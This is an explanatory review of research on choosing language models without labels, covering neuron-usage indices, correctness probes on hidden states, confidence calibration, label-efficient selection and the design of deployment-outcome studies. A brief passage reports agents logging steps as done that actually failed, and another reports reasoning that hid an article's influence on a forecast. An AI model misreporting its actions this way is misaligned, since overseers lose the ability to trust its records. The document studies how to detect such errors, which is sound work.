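Even where NEX works, it predicts benchmark accuracy without labels and doesn't show what accuracy misses. If two candidates have the same accuracy but different NEX scores, the difference counts as an error in this evaluation, although it might reflect something useful. The solutions hint at this. When a model had solved a problem correctly more than once, the solution with the highest NEX score tended to be shorter and to backtrack less. In one case it had 17,345 tokens and 61 uses of "wait", while a randomly chosen correct solution had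 21,716 tokens and 135 uses. But testers can measure length and backtracking directly from the output.

### The Model Utility Law

*Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) uses neuron activity alongside accuracy rather than in place of it, which is closer to the argument for internal criteria. The paper assumes that, of two models with the same score, the one that used fewer of its neurons is more capable. Its Model Utilization Index is the share of a model's neurons that matter for at least one question in a test. A neuron matters if its contribution to a token of the answer is in about the top 0.1% for its layer.

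Among general-purpose models, mostly of seven to nine billion parameters, the index fell as accuracy rose. With both in per cent, the fitted curve is

index = 26.049 − 3.534 × ln(accuracy)

so a model with 50% accuracy would use about 12.2% of its neurons and one with 100% accuracy about 9.8%. To rank models, Cao and colleagues divide accuracy by the square root of the index. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.5%. Their ratios were 46.2 and 55.7, which implies that they used about 3.5% and 2.3% of their neurons. The ratio therefore puts Qwen ahead, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

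Cao and colleagues ranked nine models by the ratio and by accuracy alone, then compared each ranking with a reference ranking. Averaged over six benchmarks, the Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.894 for the ratio and 0.864 for accuracy. The ratio leads only because of one benchmark, the science test ARC. Without ARC, the averages are 0.896 for the ratio and 0.903 for accuracy. Accuracy also matched the reference better on both programming tests.

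The reference ranking is a bigger problem, because Cao and colleagues ranked the nine models by hand, guided by their own plot of accuracy against the index. The ratio combines the same two quantities, so comparing it with that ranking is partly circular. They considered using public votes between models' replies, but rejected them as too dependent on style and format. They also suggest, without testing it, that the index explains why models with similar scores can feel different to users.

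A low index could belong to a mature model or to one that has not yet learned much, and a buyer would need the accuracy score to tell which. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied the index to 13 mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Newer versions were generally more accurate and used fewer neurons. But during one model's training, the index first rose along with accuracy and only later fell. On a programming test it never fell.

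Findings also conflict on whether the number of active neurons tracks correct answers within a model. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models are more often right on questions that activate fewer neurons, and uses this to choose training data. But Cao and colleagues found no significant difference in the index between correct and incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B. These findings could both be right, because the first study counts active neurons for each question separately, while the second pools a whole set.

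Buyers might find the index most useful for detecting contamination. When Cao and colleagues trained three models on the test questions of two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy and the index rose on those benchmarks but fell on unrelated tests. Legitimate specialisation in mathematics also raised both on mathematics tests, so the sign of contamination is the fall on unrelated tests. To measure that fall, the office would need a copy of the model from before the suspect training, which developers don't always release.

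### Labelling a few queries instead

An office without labels can also compare its candidates' answers without measuring neurons. *CoEval* (2026) has a panel of language models judge the answers. It gives more weight to questions that separate the candidates and to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. On 13 models, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with true accuracy, compared with 0.88 for a plain average of the judgments. Those models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, which makes them much easier to rank than 20 blends of the same two parents.

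If staff can label even a few dozen queries, they have a more direct option in Select-LLM, the method from Durmazkeser and colleagues that chooses which queries are worth labelling. It keeps a running probability Pⱼ that each model j is the best, and picks the query q with the lowest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q))

where s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the answers of models j and k. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the first two give the same answer to a query and the third gives an unrelated one, the sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the last two agree and the first differs, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The second query is the better one to label, because it separates the two leading candidates.

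After a person writes the correct answer, the method multiplies each model's probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The parameter τ controls how quickly the probability concentrates on one model. If τ is 1 and the last two models were right, the probabilities become 0.27, 0.58 and 0.15.

Durmazkeser and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times on each of 23 datasets, using existing answers from 156 models. Select-LLM needed between 14.9% (translation from Russian) and 81.8% (news summaries) fewer labels than the strongest competing method. When they accepted any model within 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the best score, Select-LLM needed fewer labels in 68 of 69 comparisons, by up to 84.78%.

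These savings are relative to other methods of choosing queries, so the office can't use them to work out how many labels it would need. Stopping very early can be risky. On GSM8K, with just enough labels for Select-LLM to find the best model in 70% of runs, the model chosen in the unluckiest 5% of runs was at least 14.4% worse than the best. With random labelling and the same number of labels, the figure was 2.4%. With enough labels to reach 80%, Select-LLM's figure fell to 2.2%. The method also depends on reliable reference answers and a program that can compare them with the models' answers. This comparison is harder for summaries than for dates or permit numbers.

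The office may not have all its queries at the start. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to queries that arrive one at a time. Its method is more likely to request a label when the plausible candidates disagree and the best model is still uncertain. The method needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than competing methods. It also reduced regret by a factor of up to 2.51. Regret is the total loss from the models used over the whole stream, minus the total loss from always using the best one.

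Nobody has compared NEX with Select-LLM on the same candidate models, but Select-LLM has clear practical advantages for the records office. It works on models from any developer, including commercial ones, and measures performance on the office's own queries. NEX would be more attractive if correct answers were very expensive to obtain, as they might be for research mathematics.

An internal score could also supply the starting probabilities for Select-LLM. The method normally starts by giving every candidate the same probability of being the best, but Durmazkeser and colleagues note that a tester with prior information could start from unequal ones. The office could then judge the score by how many labels it saved, and a misleading score would lead to extra labelling.

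## Do hidden states reveal errors that outputs do not?

NEX gives each model a single score, but staff at the records office check answers one at a time. Once they have marked some of a model's answers right or wrong, they can use those marks to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether an answer is correct. Probes are more directly connected to errors than any other internal measure. Their value to the office depends on how much information they add to the answer's text and token probabilities, which are easier to collect.

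### How to train a correctness probe

To train and test a probe, a tester:

1. has the model answer many questions with known answers, and saves one layer's hidden state at a chosen token, often the last one before the answer
2. marks each answer right or wrong
3. fits a formula that turns the hidden state into a probability of being right
4. chooses the layer using a separate set of questions
5. tests the probe on new questions, preferably of a different kind

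The formula is usually logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The estimated probability is 0.5 when w·h + b is 0, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2. Training changes only w and b, so the language model stays the same.

A hidden state may contain 4,000 numbers, so with only a few hundred marked answers the probe can fit the training set perfectly and still fail on new questions. Testers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only on questions outside the training set. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method that needs only 50 questions. It took the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, then scored each new answer by how far its hidden state lay in that direction. The method's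 accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of that of logistic regression trained on the same examples.

A probe trained on one kind of question can do worse on another kind than scoring answers by token probability. In three small models, Armstrong and colleagues learned a probe direction from school science questions and used it to choose answers on other tests. It beat token-probability scoring by 7 to 22 points on world history, but did 11 to 27 points worse on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage.

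A probe doesn't transfer well between models either. Usama and Chang's classifier did little better on a second model than always guessing the more common outcome, so the office would have to train a separate probe for each candidate model.

### From single answers to a choice of model

The office could use probes to choose a model by counting the errors left after staff have checked a fixed number of answers. Suppose staff can check and correct 100 of every 1,000 answers, and they take the ones with the lowest probe scores:

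| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 80 |
| Errors among the 100 checked | 60 | 30 |
| Errors left | 40 | 50 |

Model B is more accurate, but the office would end up with fewer errors if it chose model A. None of the studies reported here compares candidate models in this way. The studies test how well a probe detects a given model's errors, which helps an office that has already chosen a model.

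To affect the choice, a probe would also have to change how the models rank when staff use simpler signals, such as token probability. If staff used token probability to pick which answers to check, and caught 55 of A's errors and 25 of B's, A would have 45 errors left and B would have 55. The probes in the table catch five more errors in each model, so they are worth having, but the office would choose A with or without them.

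### Probes against stated confidence

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes for Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two models that reason in writing before they answer. They used 10,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and took the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. They then tested each probe on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten answers per question, and compared it with the confidence that the model stated as a number. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

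| Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across the two models and four sets, the probe beat stated confidence on calibration error, AUROC and Brier score in all 24 comparisons. For Qwen3-14B, AUROC rose from 0.81 with stated confidence to 0.91 with the probe on EntityQuestions, and from 0.71 to 0.83 on NQ-open. SimpleQA was harder, and Ministral's AUROC there reached only 0.63, up from 0.53.

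The office could get part of this improvement without hidden states. When Xi and colleagues rescaled Qwen's stated confidence using marked TriviaQA answers, its calibration error on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. On the other three datasets, its error still averaged 0.274. An office that marked answers to its own queries would be in the same position as the TriviaQA test, because it would rescale the scores and use them on the same kind of query. Its main reason to train a probe would be to better discriminate between right and wrong answers, which rescaling can't do.

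A classifier that used surface features (the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for stated confidence alone. On the other three question sets, it averaged 0.70, slightly below the 0.72 for stated confidence. The cues it learned from one set did not carry over to others, whereas the probe kept its advantage on all three.

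Much of the probe's success comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the *same* question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. Xia and colleagues had found a similar weakness in most of the output-based methods they tested.

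Errors are hardest to detect from outputs when a model makes them confidently and repeats them every time. To find such errors, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, the probe's average confidence in that answer was 0.67. This was near the bottom of the range for the methods they compared, 0.65 to 0.89, but the probe still rated these answers, on average, as more likely right than wrong. It therefore helps little with the errors for which the office most needs an internal measure.

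A developer can also train a model to state a probe's scores as its confidence. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence figures in Qwen's own answers with the probe's scores and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited answers. On the three other question sets, the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, so users of that model would get most of the benefit without access to its hidden states. ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence directly on whether answers were right and needs no probe, had a higher AUROC on those sets (0.82 against 0.78) but a slightly higher calibration error.

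### Probes on forecasts and mathematics

The results are more mixed for forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis tested three models on questions about news events. They gave each model related articles and asked for an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

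| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the first model, which Eternis had trained to forecast, the probe corrected the scale of the confidence but ranked the answers no better. When its stated confidence was about 93%, the model was right 70% of the time. A tester who knew the outcomes of some forecasts could correct this overconfidence by rescaling the stated confidence.

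The probe also improved the ranking for the two GLM models, but in some cases the reasoning it processed already contained the answer or a probability, which a person could have read. Without those cases, the gain in AUROC was clearly above zero only for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the gain was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111).

A probe on the Eternis model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that point, the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. The articles may explain much of the probe's performance, because the model was right 86–94% of the time when they mentioned the correct answer and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. A simple check of whether the articles name a plausible answer might work nearly as well.

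Sarfati and colleagues got their strongest result in competition mathematics. They trained probes on one collection of problems and tested them on 580 answers to 145 problems from other competitions. For an ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities, the best other signal. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.93 and 0.87. Hidden states clearly beat one standard output signal in this test, but the comparison did not include a score that combined several output signals.

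They also tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its forecast. They removed one article at a time and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of these, the reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation, but the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. The probe thus detected an influence that did not show in the reasoning, but so did the stated probability, and both methods require running the model with and without the article. An office could therefore check whether a document had swayed an answer by comparing outputs alone.

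### What hidden states add to the output

Beating stated confidence is a low bar, because a tester can also use the answer's wording, its token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured incremental value, which is what hidden states predict beyond all of this information together. They built one detector from the output information, added a probe's score to it, and recorded the change:

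gain = AUROC(output information + hidden state) − AUROC(output information)

The output information covered the answer chosen, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among samples. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both close to the size the office needs, on two computer security tasks. In the first, a recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and an answer containing a nonexistent number counted as an error. The second was a multiple-choice test.

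| Task and model | Output information | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probes added almost nothing on the recall task, although their AUROCs were much higher there, above 0.9. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The same invented numbers could appear in both the training and test sets, so a detector could learn to recognise them. In practice, anyone could catch these errors by looking up the number.

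The raw gains overstate the difference between the two tasks, because a detector that starts at 0.989 can gain at most 0.011. Hidden states closed a modest share of the gap to a perfect score on both tasks: 14% for both models on recall, and 16% and 17% on multiple choice.

On multiple-choice questions, the gain from adding Llama's hidden states depended on the output information they were compared with. When that information included the text of the chosen option but not the rest of the response, hidden states added 0.060. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues included the full response, the gain fell to 0.039 because some of what the probe had detected was visible in the explanation. Leaving out token probabilities and repeated answers also increased the gain, but it made the combined detector worse.

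One advantage of a probe is that it requires only one run of the model, whereas measuring agreement among samples requires several. On multiple choice, the hidden state alone also did slightly better than all the output information together. An office that can't ask every question several times might use a probe instead.

Hidden states would not have changed the choice between these two models. On both tasks, the detector for Qwen was better than the one for Llama, both with output information alone and with the probe's score added. The choice between the two GLM forecasters would also have stayed the same, because GLM-4.5-Air had the higher AUROC on both stated confidence and the probe. Two pairs of models can't establish a rule, but these results are consistent with a probe improving the checking of answers without changing which model to choose.

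*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small gain over predictions from the prompt alone. Predictions from hidden states were right 2.4 percentage points more often than the best predictions from the question's wording and category, a difference within the noise of the experiment. On obscure questions, they were right 2.5 points less often. The paper argues that this is to be expected because, although the hidden states must contain the model's own decision to answer or decline, the truth of the answer depends on the world, and the model may not represent it at all.

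### Scoring answers with 50 marked questions

The method Armstrong and colleagues used with 50 questions appears to provide strong evidence that models represent correct answers without giving them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their direction chose the right answer 80.0% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 48% for token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 28.7% to 80.4%.

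Those comparisons used a weak form of the output. The tester gave the model the question with one candidate answer at a time and took the average log-probability of that answer's tokens, whereas an ordinary multiple-choice test shows all four options together. The tester also used 50 marked questions to find the direction but none to adjust the token probabilities.

The figures show a real difference between two ways of scoring, but not that these models hold much more knowledge than appears in their ordinary answers. A fairer test would compare the direction with the answers the models choose when given all the options.

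The large gain on TruthfulQA also depended on learning the direction from other TruthfulQA questions. In the three small models, that direction raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 38 to 45 points, while the direction learned from science questions raised it by only 5 to 13. The TruthfulQA direction might detect truthfulness, or it might detect wording that the test's correct answers share. A text classifier trained on the same 50 questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

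The method failed when models wrote their own answers. On TriviaQA, Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each question and used the direction learned from science questions to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the failure to format, because the direction was learned from short answers and the models often wrote whole sentences. The office's summaries would be even less like those short answers.

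### When a probe beats the answer

Sometimes a probe beats the model's answer only because the output has a systematic bias. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether evidence supported a claim. It gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" every time, so its answers were useless. But the size of the gap between the two probabilities still depended on the evidence. Counting only a large gap as "yes" recovered most of what a probe could find.

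This was a common cause of failure across 90 combinations of model and prompt. Accuracy was lower the further the model's probabilities were from the right cut-off (Spearman correlation −0.93), and correcting the cut-off removed most of the differences between prompts. The correction is a single number, which the office could set using a few marked examples and the token probabilities. The office should try this correction before concluding that hidden states contain something the output lacks.

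The case for using hidden states is stronger when the evidence of an error lies deep in a long input. *Claim Laundering* (2026) covers agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks such as operating a phone. After each step, the agent has to judge whether the step took effect. Its record may list the step as done even though the screen shows it failed. In tests on phones, probes detected these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text. The probes also worked on apps that were not in their training data.

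An agent updating the office's permit records could make this kind of error, for example by recording an approval that the form had rejected. A probe might catch the error from the hidden state, but the office could also have a program check the record after each step. The text classifier's low score doesn't prove that the text lacks the information, because the model can detect the failure only if the screen description shows it. A stronger classifier, such as a second language model, might find it in the text.

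### Do the confidence signals agree?

The office could use whichever was cheapest of stated confidence, repeated answers and hidden states if all three ranked answers the same way. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared them in five Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters. They used three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics questions, and registered their hypotheses and pass marks before the main analysis.

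Stated confidence had almost no relation to the probe's score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.086 across all the test questions. One reason is that the models rated their confidence at 90 or more on a scale of 0 to 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Yet when Ghosh and colleagues let the same models skip questions, with two points off for a wrong answer, they skipped 26.8% of those questions. Three ways of asking for confidence (a number, a verbal label and the option to skip) also correlated only weakly with one another, from −0.07 to 0.25.

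The probe and agreement among repeated answers were moderately related in most of the tests, which is partly by design. Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict whether ten answers to the same question would disagree, rather than whether an answer was right. They then rescaled all three signals to predict correctness and compared them on 842 questions for which they had all three:

| Signal | Calibration error | Brier score |
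|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.147 |

The models got 28% of these questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 28% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.202. All three signals did better than that. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but was worst at telling right answers from wrong ones, while repeated answers were best at this but had the highest calibration error. The probe came close to repeated answers with about a tenth of the computation.

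The wording of the question may account for much of the probe's score. On factual questions, a classifier that used only the words in the prompt matched or beat the probe in 9 of 11 tests at the first layer where the probe became useful. Later layers did better. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best layer beat the word-based classifier on all six question sets, by 0.04 to 0.09 in AUROC. This probably overstates the gains, because they come from the best of 21 layers on about 100 questions per set.

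Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities rather than with probes. They gave eight classification tasks to 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On individual questions, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its chosen option averaged 0.135. When they averaged each signal for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48.

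Both studies found more agreement between averages than between scores for single answers. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the correlation rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after they rescaled each signal separately for every model and question set, mostly because all the signals were then lower on hard sets than on easy ones. An office deciding which answers to check needs agreement on single answers, so a high correlation between averages would falsely reassure it.

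Agreement between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show that either is right. Zhang and colleagues found that the two agreed fairly well on one task, about humorous misspellings of names, although the models often chose the wrong answer. Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the question. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant text to the prompt raised it and weakened its link to token probability.

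*Not One Belief* (2026) cites two earlier results that may explain the weak agreement. In one, a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later give or withhold its answer than of whether the answer was right. In the other, the hidden-state direction that tracked accuracy was almost at right angles to the one that tracked stated confidence. A model may therefore state its confidence largely without using the information that a correctness probe uses.

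Weak agreement is useful if each signal carries some information of its own, because combining them can catch errors that either alone would miss. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging answers that have high stated confidence but low token probability. The office could do that with any open-weight model, without a probe. Choosing a model because its signals agree would be harder to justify, since a model can be consistently wrong on all of them.

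### Unstable states behind correct answers

Probes are used to detect wrong answers, but in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) looked for signs of trouble inside models that had answered correctly. They asked five models that process both images and text to choose which of two captions better matched an image. One caption was correct, and the other had an altered object, attribute, relation or word order. They repeated each test with the captions swapped and kept only the cases in which the model was right both times.

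They then measured how far the altered caption moved the hidden state just before the answer, compared with a caption that fitted the image:

distance = 1 − cos(h, h₀)

Here h is the hidden state with the altered caption and h₀ is the one with the fitting caption. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Any change of wording moves the hidden state a little, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the distance for a caption that used different words but kept the meaning.

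| Model | Right in both orders | Distance, same meaning | Distance, altered meaning | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 83.8% | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 80.1% | 0.065 | 0.133 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 83.9% | 0.136 | 0.266 | 0.129 |
| Gemma3-4B | 78.7% | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| InternVL3-2B | 84.9% | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

The excess was positive in all five models, so correct choices can come with quite different hidden states. It remained when Zhao and colleagues compared cases with similar gaps between the probabilities of the two answers, so it isn't just another measure of how close the model came to choosing the wrong answer.

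This movement may not be a weakness. A model has to represent a false caption differently from a true one to reject it, so a large excess could equally mean that the model distinguishes them well. In the Qwen family, the excess grew almost sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share of cases that the models got right in both orders hardly changed. A buyer who took movement for instability and chose the model with the smallest excess would have picked Gemma3-4B, which had the lowest share of correct cases in the table.

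In several of the models, captions from unrelated images moved the hidden state more than subtly altered captions did, although an unrelated caption should be easier to reject. How far the hidden state moves therefore doesn't simply track how hard the decision was.

Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the excess predicts later errors, and they state that the excess is not evidence of failure in use. They could test this by taking cases that a model got right with similar answer probabilities, grouping them by the size of the excess, and asking the model about the same images in a new format, such as free descriptions. If the model made more mistakes on the images with a large excess, the hidden states would have indicated a risk of error that the correct answers did not.

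## How would an internal criterion be tested against deployment outcomes?

A measure has criterion validity if it tracks the result people care about. For the records office, that result is a deployment outcome, meaning something staff can record in real use, such as a wrong date that reached a resident. Researchers have compared internal measures with benchmark accuracy, next-token loss, the correctness of single answers and another language model's ratings, but none of those studies compared them with records of real use.

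Chakraborty and colleagues recommend latent profiles for choosing and monitoring models, but they checked the profiles against two outside benchmarks and an AI judge. The judge's ratings show that a result doesn't depend on one scoring program, but not what happens when a resident's letter arrives with a page missing or a clerk copies a wrong answer into a permit. Chen and colleagues tested NEX against benchmark accuracy, the score that an internal criterion is supposed to improve on.

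A correlation with a benchmark does not carry over to whatever the benchmark itself correlates with. If a measure correlates at a with a benchmark, and the benchmark at b with an outcome, then the correlation between the measure and the outcome can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, this is 0.48 ± 0.48, so the correlation between the measure and the outcome could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

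### Good scores and poor results in use

A medical trial shows how far a language model's performance in use can fall short of its test score. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to name a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

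| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. They often left out details the model needed and did not always pick the right suggestion from its reply. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, and these simulated conversations did not predict the failures either.

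Much of the loss therefore occurred between the model and the person. A latent profile is computed from fixed texts, without a user, so it contains no information about that exchange. A profile might still have predicted the results, but Bean and colleagues did not compute one, and three models would have been too few to tell. Although the trial used invented scenarios rather than patients' own records, it gives the office a good reason to measure what staff and model achieve together, as well as what the model writes.

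### Writing down the prediction first

Researchers would first choose a single measure and specify exactly how to compute it. For the entropy floor, they would specify the texts, the prefix lengths, and whether to take the minimum or the average. These choices matter because changing the prefix lengths alone could weaken or strengthen the floor's link to Chakraborty and colleagues' ambiguity task.

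The researchers would also write down the direction of the relationship they expect before the test. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a model with the lowest entropy may be better for tasks where hallucination is the main risk, but they also warn that an extremely low floor may indicate premature overconfidence. Either idea could be right, but together they would let a researcher explain a good or bad result after seeing it. A usable prediction would be, for example, that among models of seven to nine billion parameters, those with a lower entropy floor will put fewer invented facts in case summaries.

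Three internal measures and four outcomes give 12 correlations. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one p-value below 0.05, so it would be wrong to test them all and report only the best result. The researchers could instead pick one main comparison and label the other 11 as exploratory.

Researchers can run a small version of the same test on a new model. After their main analysis, Chakraborty and colleagues ran a ninth model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the pattern task. It scored 0.844, almost the same as Qwen-7B's 0.842. They describe this run as exploratory. Anyone repeating the exercise with another new model could compute the participation ratio first, publish the score it implies, and only then run the task.

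### Which outcomes to record

The records office could record four outcomes:

| Outcome | What counts | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Costly errors | a wrong answer that someone had to correct after it left the office | nobody notices some errors |
| Escalations | a request that the model or a clerk passed to a specialist | some requests ought to go to a specialist |
| Completed tasks | a request closed with no further work within 30 days | residents may give up without complaining |
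| Failures after a change | extra errors in the month after a form or rule changes | other things may change in the same month |

Unnoticed errors are a particular problem for testing the entropy floor. Chakraborty and colleagues, citing earlier research, point out that people tend to trust confident answers too much. If a model with a low floor also wrote in a more confident tone, staff might catch fewer of its mistakes, and its recorded error rate would be too low. To correct for this, a reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote each answer could check a random 5% of the answers, whether or not anyone complained.

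An office has to combine the outcomes to choose a model, and its choice can depend on how it weights them. Suppose that per 1,000 requests, model P makes 20 serious errors and escalates 150 requests, while model Q makes 35 serious errors and escalates 60. Each escalation takes six minutes of staff time. If a serious error takes an hour to correct, P requires 2,100 minutes of staff time and Q requires 2,460. If it takes half an hour, P requires 1,500 minutes and Q requires 1,410. The office should therefore set the weights before it sees any results.

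### Matching the candidates and assigning the requests

A buyer needs to know whether an internal measure can distinguish models that otherwise look alike, so the study would compare models of similar size and accuracy. It would be better to match accuracy on the office's own marked queries than on a public benchmark, which some of the models may have seen in training. With 400 queries and an accuracy near 80%, each score has a standard error of two percentage points, so matched models may still differ slightly in accuracy, and the analysis should also adjust for it. The drawback of matching is that similar models will probably have similar outcomes, and small differences are harder to detect.

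A program would then send each incoming request to a randomly chosen model, without showing staff its name. If staff chose the model, they might give the hard requests to the one they trusted most. Suppose every model fails on 2% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones. A model whose requests are 80% hard will then fail on 8.4% of them, and one whose requests are 20% hard will fail on 3.6%, even though the two models are equally good. Follow-up questions would have to go to the model that answered the original request, since they depend on its reply.

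The office could also run every candidate model on each request but show staff only one answer. Reviewers could then compare the models on the same files, which would remove differences in difficulty. They could not tell from the unseen answers whether a clerk would have caught a mistake, so this method could supplement random assignment but not replace it.

Everything around the model has to stay the same too. An AI agent combines a model with other software, called a harness. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If the office gave one candidate model a better search tool for finding old case files, the study would partly measure the search tool.

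Because real residents would receive the answers, only models that had already passed the office's ordinary tests should take part, and staff should keep checking answers as usual.

### Comparing the measure with cheaper information

An internal measure could predict costly errors well and still be useless to a buyer, if the same prediction were available from the model's size. The researchers would therefore fit two formulas to the results:

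baseline cost = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × log(size) + b₃ × calibration error + b₄ × answer length

full cost = the same terms, fitted again, + b₅ × internal measure

Incremental value is how much better the full formula predicts than the baseline does, on models that the researchers did not use to fit either one. It can be negative, because an uninformative extra term makes predictions for new models slightly worse.

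Answer length belongs in the baseline because it correlated with accuracy almost as well as NEX did. The baseline could also include AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, because an office that checks the least confident answers depends on that separation more than on calibration.

Better predictions don't always lead to a better choice. An internal measure that only corrected the order of the worst two models on each shortlist would improve the predictions without saving any staff time. The study should therefore also report selection regret, measured in staff time rather than accuracy points. The researchers could draw thousands of random shortlists of five from the models they had tested. For each shortlist, they would record which model each formula picked and how much more staff time that model required than the best of the five. If the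 baseline's picks required an average of 41 more hours a month than the best model, and the full formula's picks required 38, using the internal measure would save three hours a month, which an office could weigh against the work of profiling its candidates.

### How many models the study needs

In this study each model supplies one data point, however many requests it handles. To detect a true correlation r at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that 80 out of 100 such studies would find it, a researcher needs about

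n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))²

independent models. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

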